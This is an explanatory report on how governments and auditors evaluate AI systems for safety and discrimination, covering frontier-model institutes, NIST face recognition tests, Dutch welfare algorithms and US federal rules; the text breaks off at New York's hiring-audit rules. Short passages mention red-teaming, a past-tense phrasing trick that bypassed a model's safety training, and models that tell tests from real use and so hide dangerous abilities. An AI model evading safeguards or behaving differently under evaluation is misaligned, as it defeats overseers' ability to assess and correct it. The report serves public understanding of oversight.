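# Government evaluation of AI systems for safety and discrimination, and the role of private self-regulation

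## What it means for a government to evaluate an AI system

Governments test AI systems for danger and discrimination. A dangerous system might help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network, or it might act outside its instructions. A system discriminates if it gives worse results to some groups of people than to others.

An evaluation is a planned test of an AI system to answer a stated question, with a recorded result. The system may do one narrow task, such as ranking job applicants or comparing faces, or it may be a general-purpose model that writes, programs and answers questions. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. Developers add safeguards to these models, which limit what a system will do or who may use it. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, and restricting access to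 approved customers.

Developers also evaluate their own models, and they know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how it did on internal tests. They keep much of this information private, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Outsiders do find problems that developers miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the British and American governments that found safety problems before release, which the developers then addressed.

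### Two questions, two kinds of test

In a safety test, the tester tries to elicit the system's worst behaviour. Much of this work is red-teaming, a systematic search for inputs that make a model misbehave. The average answer hardly matters, so if 999 attempts to get instructions for a nerve agent fail and one succeeds, that one success counts as a finding, because a determined person can also try a thousand times.

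The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, houses a small institute that tests frontier models. According to NIST (2026), developers often supply the institute with models whose safeguards they have weakened or removed. This lets the institute see what the models are capable of doing. Measuring how hard the safeguards are to get around requires a separate test with them in place.

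A safety test that finds no problem is weaker evidence than one that finds a problem. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who bypassed a model's safety training by phrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Nobody can list every such trick in advance, so a clean result means only that the testers did not find a problem in the time and with the access they had.

A discrimination test compares rates between groups. A single rejection is very little evidence of discrimination, since somebody has to be rejected. If hiring software passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the impact ratio is 42% divided by 60%, or 0.7. This ratio is central to New York City's rules on hiring software. For face recognition, the tester may compare false match rates, the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly reports as a match.

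The two kinds of test also have different practical requirements. Someone testing for discrimination wants the system in its ordinary state, working on the sort of people it will be used on. The tester must know each person's group and have enough people in each group that chance alone doesn't explain the gap. Clever prompting doesn't help with any of this. A model can refuse every question about nerve agents and still mark down women's job applications, and neither test would reveal what the other does.

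American lawyers further divide discrimination into disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one protected group more than another without adequate justification, whatever the intent. For example, a restaurant owner who refuses to hire women as waiters is engaging in disparate treatment. If he instead hires only people who are at least 1.80 metres tall, the rule applies to both sexes but excludes far more women than men. Unless he can show that the work requires that height, the rule has a disparate impact.

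A tester can look for disparate treatment in software by submitting the same application twice and changing only the applicant's sex. That test would miss the height rule, and software can come up with such rules without anyone writing them. The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other federal agencies, explains how. Automated systems look for patterns in large amounts of data, and some of those patterns track race, sex or another protected trait. The data may also reflect past discrimination or leave some groups out, and developers may misjudge who will use the system and for what. Often people can't tell from a system's internal workings whether it is fair, and sometimes even the developer can't.

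Commentators disagree about whether one public body should evaluate AI systems for both safety and discrimination. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes the November 2023 workshop at which NIST began to set up its testing institute. Oduro asked for all the working groups to consider concerns such as bias, because these affect every part of AI evaluation. NIST did not take this up, and a planned group on society and technology became a group on safety and security. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a commentary published by Hyperdimensional in early 2025, argues the opposite case, that a definition of "AI safety" ranging from algorithmic bias to human extinction made the subject partisan and left officials without a workable programme.

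Separate teams seem sensible because the methods have so little in common, but one of the teams might never be set up, or might be forgotten. Bengio and colleagues covered bias in the 2025 edition of their report and left it out in 2026 to concentrate on new risks from the most capable models. They expected other bodies, including a United Nations panel, to cover the rest.

### The public bodies involved

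Several kinds of public body examine AI systems, and their powers differ a great deal.

- Measurement laboratories work out how to measure something and then measure it. NIST runs face recognition programs from many vendors on the same photographs and counts the errors. It does not decide who may sell or use them.
- Testing institutes examine frontier models, often in a pre-deployment test, which is an evaluation before public release. Britain has the AI Security Institute (the UK institute). The American counterpart is the institute inside NIST (the US institute), which began as the AI Safety Institute and now, after two changes of name, goes by the initials CAISSI.
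- Regulators and civil-rights agencies enforce laws that mostly predate modern AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, banned a company from using face recognition for surveillance after the company had deployed it improperly, as the Department of Justice and its partner agencies recount.
- Public auditors check the government's own work, usually on behalf of parliament. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published an examination of nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using.
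- Courts decide whether somebody broke the law, and they depend largely on the evidence that the parties bring. The Department of Justice has argued before a federal court that the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing, covers software that screens prospective tenants.

### What an evaluation depends on

What an evaluation can achieve depends on largely the same conditions whichever body conducts it: access to the system, legal power to demand that access, money and staff, freedom to publish, and power to act on the result.

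*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access that evaluators can have to a model. With "black-box" access, the lowest level, they send the model questions, read the answers, and get minimal information about how the developer built it. With "white-box" access, the highest, they can examine the model's internal workings and get comprehensive information about how it was built. "Grey-box" access lies in between. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, which makes their conclusions less certain. A public body that tests for discrimination may care less about the model's internal workings. It needs the record of decisions, including the sex or race of the people concerned, and an employer or a welfare office may hold that record rather than the developer.

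An inspector with statutory power can insist on examining an AI system when its owner refuses. The US institute cannot, and leading companies work with it before releasing their models "on a voluntary basis", according to NIST. Under this arrangement, the company can in principle decide which model to hand over, when, and for how long. Brundage and colleagues describe something similar for private evaluators, who usually get access to non-public information through one-off contracts. The public rarely sees the terms of these contracts, and the developer has considerable influence over the timing and scope of the work.

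Money and staff matter more to an office that tests AI systems than they might to one that mainly reads documents, because testing requires computing power and people whom AI companies also want to hire. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, of November 2026, puts the US institute's yearly allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. In August, CNN had put it at under $15 million, with roughly 30 staff. The exact ratio is uncertain, but the gap is large by either figure.

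Resources also affect who decides what a test is about. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI institutes. In one exercise on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human help), Kenya's institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computers, funds or model access behind it were at most partly independent. Twelve projects is a small sample, and the researchers worked from published documents, so they may have missed informal arrangements. But it seems hard to dispute their point that an evaluator who borrows computing time for one project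 may be unable to repeat the test when the next model comes out.

If a tester doesn't publish its findings, buyers can't use them and other researchers can't check them. A company may restrict publication by contract, and a government can stop its own testers from publishing. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the US institute to pause its public reports on AI models. Adan and colleagues also draw on earlier research to argue that evaluators who rely on a company's resources have a reason to avoid findings that might end their access, even if nobody tells them to.

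Finally, somebody has to be able to act on the results. The Federal Trade Commission has required firms to destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. The testing institutes have no comparable power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a commentary from July 2026, points out that no one in the US government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to heed the US institute, and that the UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either, though it seems to carry more weight with the rest of its government. Such influence is real but hard to measure, and ministers can withdraw it without changing any law.

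### Company rules, audits and government tests

Government testing is one of several ways to check an AI system. Another is self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own rules. Many AI developers have safety policies of this kind, which set out what the company will do if a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues list twelve developers' policies and the risks each one covers. Only two, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere, mention discrimination.

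An audit is an examination of a system or an organisation against a rule or standard, by someone other than its maker. Bengio and colleagues use the word more loosely to include reviews that an organisation carries out on itself. An auditor may run evaluations, but may also check claims, such as a company's statement that it ran certain tests. Much depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether the company can cancel the audit. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that under the accord AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, the companies themselves are to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

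A company cannot simply decline an audit that the law requires, even if the auditor is a private firm. In July 2026, six members of the US House of Representatives proposed such a law for the most powerful AI models. According to Reuters (2026), developers would have to submit their models to independent security audits, and the Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors because they don't want society to depend on companies assessing themselves, and they doubt that governments alone will have the expertise and speed needed. An auditor that depends on a company's fees may treat it leniently, so they propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies, and standard contract terms so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor. These rules would need enforcement,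 and the researchers call for a body to oversee the auditors, with government approval of its standards.

In direct government testing, public employees evaluate the AI system. The company's participation can still be voluntary, as it is with the US institute, so a government may test a system without having the power to require the test.

The Associated Press report compares AI evaluation with car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, crashes cars carrying dummies into walls. Government researchers analyse what happened to the dummies and share the data with the public, and the agency sets national safety standards that manufacturers must meet. In November 2026, the United States had no common test for frontier models, no results that buyers could look up and no binding rules for developers. The US institute had stopped publishing,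 and President Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration had not explained how it would check on them.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight. An agent could pass and still have made a serious mistake along the way, which a tester would notice only by reviewing every step.

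Crash-test powers alone would not close the gap, because cars are easier to test than AI systems. A developer can alter an AI system after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected until the model is on the market.

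## Face recognition: government laboratories measure who is misidentified

Testing face recognition software resembles a car crash test more than testing a frontier model does. The software compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. A tester who knows who is in each photograph can count the mistakes in total and separately for men and women, young and old people, or people born in Poland and people born in Ghana. NIST has reported differences in error rates between such groups since 2017.

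### How NIST runs the tests

Developers choose whether to take part, and they send NIST finished software. According to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, a developer entering the video tests signs an agreement, adapts the software to a published programming interface, runs it through a validation package and sends it in encrypted form. Participation is free and open to developers worldwide. In the main tests, a developer can submit a new algorithm every four months, according to NIST.

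NIST then runs the software on photographs that government agencies collected, such as mugshots and visa pictures. The developers never see these photographs, so they can't tune their software to them. NIST treats the software as a black box and doesn't need to know how it works. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), one of the NIST scientists behind the tests, stresses that the results are neither a certificate nor advice on what to buy.

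Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as matches, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects.

A higher threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so the two rates need to be read together. NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm and uses it for every group. In NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, that threshold gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000 comparisons. The two people in each pair are of the same sex, age group and region of birth, which makes the test much harder because algorithms are less likely to confuse people who differ in these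 traits. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) mentions an earlier government study in which pairing people by age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as pairing them at random.

All this concerns one-to-one comparison, such as checking a traveller's face against a passport. In a one-to-many search, the software compares one photograph with a whole database. For these searches, NIST measures how often the software returns a match for someone who is not in the database. This measure matters most to the police and to shops, because their software may wrongly pick out someone who has only walked past a camera.

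### The 2019 study

Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American mugshots and pictures from applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the others the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

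False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the high-quality application photographs, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false match rates, and people from Eastern Europe the lowest. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and African Americans and Asians also had raised rates. Most algorithms produced two to five times as many false matches for women as for men, and false match rates were higher in children and the elderly than in middle-aged adults.

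Some algorithms developed in China reversed part of this pattern, with low false match rates for East Asian faces, probably because the developers trained them on more East Asian faces. However, Grother and colleagues didn't test what caused any of the differences, and they didn't use surveillance video or pictures from the internet.

False non-match rates depended heavily on the quality of the photograph. Black people had the lowest rates in the mugshots, which police take with standard lighting and equipment. In the poorer border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Better cameras and lighting can therefore fix part of the problem, but they do much less for false matches, which occur even in excellent photographs because the software gives two different faces too high a similarity score.

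### Why one threshold harms groups unequally

Suppose that a system makes 50,000 comparisons between different people in each of two groups. At the chosen threshold, the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 for the first group and 1 in 1,000 for the second. The arithmetic is simple:

- First group: 50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5 false alerts.
- Second group: 50,000 ÷ 1,000 = 50 false alerts.

If a shop has a watchlist of 1,000 people, the software compares each customer with all 1,000, so 50 customers produce 50,000 comparisons. Customers in the second group would each get an average of one false match, assuming that the people on the list belong to the same group. This is why a false match rate that sounds tiny can be useless for searching a large database.

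The operator could raise the threshold until the second group gets only 5 false alerts, but the system would then miss more of the people it is supposed to find. Setting a separate threshold for each group usually isn't possible, because the system can't adjust itself to whoever is in the photograph, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out. Many academic studies held the false match rate equal across groups and compared only the missed matches, which hid the problem. Grother and colleagues object that this method amounts to using a different threshold for each group, which real systems don't do.

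The consequences of an error depend on how face recognition is used. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, she can try again. A false match lets a stranger unlock the phone, so phones are less secure for groups with a high false match rate. When authorities search for deported people, they may detain a legitimate visitor because of a false match, while a missed match benefits the person they are looking for.

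Police investigations often work without a threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, whether or not the right person is in the database, and an officer looks through them. Unequal false match rates then matter less than what the officer does with the list. People are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces, and Grother rates the software as far better at it. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and was held for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant.

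### What the newer tests show

NIST still publishes results by demographic group, though not all of them are recent. In June 2026, its online summary of one-to-one results still had tables dated 5 March 2025. NIST updated its guide to the one-to-many results on 22 December 2025. The general accuracy rankings have continued to change. *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a March 2026 article in Biometric Update, counts more than 350 algorithms in the one-to-one test.

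Overall accuracy has improved a lot. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database of 12 million other people, and the ten algorithms he tested found him from a photograph taken ten years later with his head turned 90 degrees. But some groups remain hard to recognise. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males ten years after they had entered the database as young teenagers.

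Large differences in false match rates also remain. In June 2026 Grother showed results for an algorithm by the company Innovatrics, with the threshold set for an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 for Eastern Europeans and 1 in 1,550 for West Africans, more than 15 times as high. In a one-to-many test of another algorithm, 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women returned a false match, at a threshold meant to produce 1 in 500.

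In the guide to the one-to-many results, East Asian women had about 200 times as many false matches as Eastern European women in one example, and West African women had about 19 times as many in another. The number of people from each group in the database also affects these figures, because more entries mean more chances of a false match. The database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women.

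A rough correction is to divide each ratio by the relative number of entries from that group, which assumes that false matches rise in proportion to the entries from a person's own group. The ratio for East Asian women then falls from 200 to about 60. For West African women it rises from 19 to about 50, because the database had fewer entries from their group. NIST warns that the raw rates don't carry over to other databases, so a police force or shop would have to test the system on its own database.

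### The industry's reply

Companies and their allies answered the 2019 study by pointing to the best algorithms. They also complained, fairly, that much of the earlier debate relied on two studies of software that guesses whether a face is male or female, which is a different task from recognising a person. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* quotes Grother and colleagues on this point.

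The trade group was also right that there are exceptions. Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false matches between groups for some one-to-many algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC. In one example in the 2025 guide, no group has more than three times the false match rate of Eastern European women. Large differences between groups are therefore not inevitable in face recognition.

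The argument is weaker for accurate algorithms in general than for these exceptions. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), by the American technology think tank ITIF, reports that five of the 17 most accurate one-to-one algorithms had false non-match rates below 1% in every demographic group. That is a good result, but it concerns the error that varied least. A Security Industry Association analysis (2020) cites false match rates of less than 1% despite the differences between groups. A false match rate of 1% would produce 500 false alerts in the 50,000 comparisons above.

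An algorithm can also do very well on one error and badly on the other. In July 2022 the company Corsight claimed to lead the industry in reducing bias. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that Corsight's false non-match rate for the worst-off group was only 1.01 times the average across groups, but its false match rate was 20.63 times the average. The average here is the geometric mean, which a single very high rate raises less than it would an ordinary average. The newer Innovatrics result supports the same conclusion, since in March 2026 Biometric Update named that company among those with the most accurate submissions.

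Vendors mostly advertise their rank. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's one-to-many test. That may well be true, but a buyer who cares about discrimination needs the false match rates by group for the exact version on offer. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that developers entered the tests mainly to reduce missed matches overall. NIST planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false match rates across groups. Its present tables report results this way, but nothing requires developers to respond.

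### British tests of police systems

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has tested systems as the police use them. Its 2023 study for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police included live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. Around 400 volunteers took part. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers it was looking for. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, it produced a false alert for about 1 passer-by in 6,000 at that threshold.

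The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at that threshold. At lower thresholds, Black people triggered more false alerts than others. The Metropolitan Police therefore adopted a threshold of 0.6 or higher. This is a sensible use of the study, though a real difference could have gone undetected because there were so few false alerts.

In December 2025 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, published the laboratory's test of a different system, which police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. At one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The combined figure for Black people obscures a large difference between women, at 9.9%, and men, at 0.4%.

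The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm and would test it in early 2026. The Guardian reported that police leaders had learned of the bias more than a year before publication. They had ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which reduces false matches, but withdrew the order when forces complained of losing leads. With the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%.

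### The order against Rite Aid

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using face recognition for surveillance. The company had used the technology in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The software sent alerts to employees, who followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. They searched an 11-year-old girl.

The commission found thousands of false matches, and higher false-positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and had put many poor-quality pictures in its database. Grother shows that comparing very low-resolution images can produce high similarity scores for two different people.

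The commission relied on its general power to act against unfair business practices, so it didn't need a law on face recognition. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement with a five-year ban. It also had to delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. By then the company had stopped using the system, after about eight years. The order applied only to Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in 2025.

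## Welfare and other public services: auditors examine the state's own algorithms

Parents in the Netherlands who need childcare benefit can apply only to the tax authority, whereas shoppers can avoid a pharmacy chain that misidentifies people. The authority used software to select applications for closer review. From at least March 2016 until October 2018, the software raised the risk scores of applicants who were not Dutch.

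### How the benefits model scored parents

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax authority's benefits office pays before it checks applications, so a parent who fills in a form wrongly may have to repay a large sum. In 2013 the office began using a risk model to catch incorrect applications early. The fullest account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) completed in July 2020.

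The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. This produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each month the model scored every application from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled the incorrect examples. According to one employee, officials manually checked the 100 highest-scoring applications. The office said they checked all applications scoring above 0.8, topped up with the next highest-scoring ones. The officials could hold back payment and ask for documents, but they could not see why the model had selected a particular parent.

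The model's nationality indicator recorded only whether an applicant was Dutch, and a Dutch citizen with a second passport counted as Dutch. The scorecards had no indicator for dual nationality, although Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) describes the earlier case as one in which dual nationality was treated as a risk. Officials did look up second nationalities in separate fraud searches. A foreign applicant also needed points on other indicators to get a high score.

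The nationality indicator was a poor measure of entitlement. The office had a reason to consider nationality, since foreigners can claim the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully. But a German registered in a Dutch town was entitled to the benefit on the same terms as a Dutch parent, and the model still assigned that person the same extra risk as somebody with no right to stay. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that combining nationality with municipal registration and residence permits would have predicted entitlement better and singled out fewer people for being foreign. Because this alternative existed, the regulator found the indicator unnecessary and therefore unlawful. It also found the indicator discriminatory, because the model treated comparable applicants differently, disadvantaging one group without an objective justification. It did not find racial discrimination,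 because it had too little evidence that the use of nationality amounted to sorting people by race or ethnic origin.

Some of the fraud searches were cruder than the model. In January 2014, after a tip about fraud, officials retrieved data on 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. They analysed the data and found no connection between nationality and misuse of the benefit. The next month they did the same with 363 Bulgarians.

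In November 2021 the regulator imposed three fines totalling €2.75 million, one each for storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities, the indicator in the model, and the fraud searches. It raised the last two fines because those practices were discriminatory. The junior minister responsible apologised in a letter to parliament and said she would not contest the fines (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). The office had stopped using the model in July 2020.

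The model only chose whom to check, and much of the scandal's damage came from what officials did next. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the number of parents and caregivers falsely accused of fraud in the tens of thousands. The national ombudsman had already concluded in 2017 that the benefits office was disproportionately harsh. Even with a fairer model, the same office would presumably still have made false accusations, though they would have been spread more evenly.

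### What legal powers added

The regulator received a tip in April 2017 and another in July. It questioned the tax authority, which replied that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not select people for checks by nationality. A tester who relied on cooperation would have had little choice but to accept this answer or give up.

The regulator had the power to demand files and did so in writing four times. It also visited two offices, where it questioned the director and current and former staff and examined the computer systems. In April 2019 the director conceded that the 2017 answer had been wrong or incomplete. The eight scorecards the regulator obtained were the best evidence in the case because they listed the model's indicators. Amnesty International found that parents, journalists and even other oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about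 the model.

Despite its legal powers, the regulator could not recover records that no longer existed. The tax authority said it had used the nationality indicator since 2013, but nobody had documented the model's training before March 2016, so the regulator confirmed the indicator's use only from that month. An employee had deleted the results of a monthly search on nationality, citing privacy rules. In June 2020, three weeks before the regulator finished its report, the tax authority disclosed another search that included nationality. The regulator left this search out of the report to publish on time.

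### The Court of Audit's nine algorithms

The data protection authority investigated one benefit after a complaint, whereas the Netherlands Court of Audit went looking for problems in algorithms still in use. The government had no list of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the auditors drew one up in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The list covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics.

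The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full Dutch report, then applied the list to nine algorithms. An algorithm passed if the organisation had taken measures against all the main risks, and failed if any important risk remained high. Three passed and six failed.

| User | Task of the algorithm | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-testing office | Helps judge medical fitness to drive | Passed | |
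| Fine-collection agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Passed | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals for welfare checks | Passed | |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores requests for pandemic business support | Failed | IT security |
| Tax authority's benefits office | Helps assess rent benefit | Failed | IT security |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | Failed | IT security |
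| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Failed | No check for bias, no privacy assessment |
| Justice ministry's migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreigners | Failed | Outsourced without clear responsibilities |
| National Office for Identity Data | Judges the quality of passport photographs | Failed | Outsourced, and the office cannot check how it works |

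Half of the failures were ordinary computer security problems that had little to do with discrimination. The Enterprise Agency, the benefits office and the Social Insurance Bank couldn't show that only authorized employees had access to the data and the algorithm. Someone who can change the rules for pensions without being noticed can harm a lot of pensioners.

The passport case is closer to the face recognition tests. A supplier had developed the software under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm, so the identity office could not verify that it judged photographs correctly. The auditors warned that this could lead to discrimination. They could not say whether the software did discriminate, because they didn't run it on photographs of different groups, as NIST would have done.

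The audit as a whole examined precautions and did not compare results between groups, so a pass is weak evidence of fairness. Most of the organisations had not looked for bias, and the Algemene Rekenkamer concluded only that it could not rule bias out. The sample is also weak evidence about the government in general, because the auditors deliberately chose algorithms they thought were risky. The three that passed were all technically simple.

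The auditors could publish findings and make recommendations, but it was up to ministers to act on them. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the state secretary for digitisation acted at once, while the responses of the police and the migration service were "particularly worrying". The auditors had wanted to include the childcare model, but they examined only algorithms in use, and the tax authority had already switched it off. They noted that without the model, checking applications took more people.

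### Student grants: neutral rules, unequal checks

In the Netherlands, students who live away from home receive about €2,200 a year more in basic grant than those who live with their parents, and some students lie about their address. Between 2012 and 2023 DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a simple set of rules, with no nationality indicator, to decide whom to suspect. Students got a higher risk score if they were in vocational education, if they were young, and if they lived close to their parents.

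DUO's rules led it to check students with a non-European migration background more often than others, although no rule used a forbidden trait and each looks reasonable. For example, a student who claims to live two streets from her parents is a more plausible suspect than one who has moved across the country. In the American terms explained earlier, the problem with DUO's rules is disparate impact, whereas the childcare model used nationality explicitly.

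Journalists discovered the pattern by asking lawyers about their clients. The education ministry then hired the consultancy PwC, which concluded in March 2024 that DUO had discriminated indirectly (Dutch News, *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes*, 2024). But DUO had no record of its students' origins, so investigators had been relying on surnames and estimates.

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied figures on migration background to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch research organisation, which used them to compare groups across more than 250,000 students. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that even among students with a low risk score, those of non-European descent received more visits from inspectors. The score can't explain that difference, which Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation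 after discriminatory fraud checks* attributes to the next step, when employees reviewed the algorithm's results by hand and chose whom to visit. Testing the software alone would therefore have underestimated the discrimination. The manual review had added to it, although many rules on automated decisions rely on human checks as a safeguard.

In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million for some 10,000 current and former students, according to Dutch News' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024). That averages about €6,100 each and covers both the fines and the grants that DUO had reclaimed. Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* warned of a long wait. The first payments, reported in Delta's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO*, totalled €200,000 for several dozen people.

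This scrutiny came late. DUO's rules had been in use for more than ten years before journalists noticed the pattern. The benefits office had removed the nationality indicator in October 2018, almost two years before the regulator's report, because it no longer helped to predict errors. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021 but did not end such practices. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) quotes the data protection authority as saying that "very little has changed". The EU's AI Act will require some checks before public bodies use such systems, which might catch problems earlier.

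### The US government's rules for its own agencies

In the United States, the White House has tried to make federal agencies test AI systems before the systems harm anyone. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024, under President Biden. It applied to AI that served as a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety, including decisions on public benefits. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt a list of minimum practices for these systems or stop using them.

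For AI that affected rights, an agency had to test whether the system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. It also had to consider whether harmless-looking data could stand in for a protected trait, a check that DUO's rules should have had too. If the agency couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system. It had to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, such as a refusal of benefits, and where practicable let them choose a human decision instead.

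President Trump ordered a revision in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which merges the rights and safety categories into "high-impact" AI. The new version keeps many of the old requirements. Agencies must still test before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train staff, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. The assessment should still consider civil rights. But M-25-21 drops the separate requirement to test for disparities between demographic groups, as well as the requirements to notify people of adverse decisions and let them opt out. An appeal is less useful to people who, like the Dutch parents, don't know that software was involved.

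Both memoranda let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The second ground is broad, and the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system. M-25-21 also exempts small, temporary pilot projects under certain conditions.

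The administration made the change so that agencies could move faster, because it regarded the Biden rules as needless bureaucracy that kept them from adopting useful technology. It also objected to what it saw as ideology in AI policy, which later led to rules on buying "unbiased" AI. The complaint about bureaucracy deserves some weight, since the Dutch auditors also found that doing without an algorithm has drawbacks. But it is a better argument for reducing forms than for dropping the notice to people whose benefits an agency has refused, because that notice adds only a few sentences to a letter the agency has to send anyway.

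Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the new practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. Outsiders can track compliance mainly through the agencies' own lists of AI uses and their published summaries of waivers. Neither memorandum provides for an inspector who can visit an agency, ask for the scorecard and question the staff. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, has a legal right to agency records, but it must first decide to investigate.

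## Hiring software in New York: a public duty carried out by private auditors

The White House memoranda apply only to federal agencies, but New York City has regulated private employers' hiring software since July 2023. It was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. Private auditors carry out the audits, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for catching employers who don't get them.

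The City Council passed the law in November 2021. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, as CIO Dive reported, after the department revised its draft rules twice.

### What employers have to do

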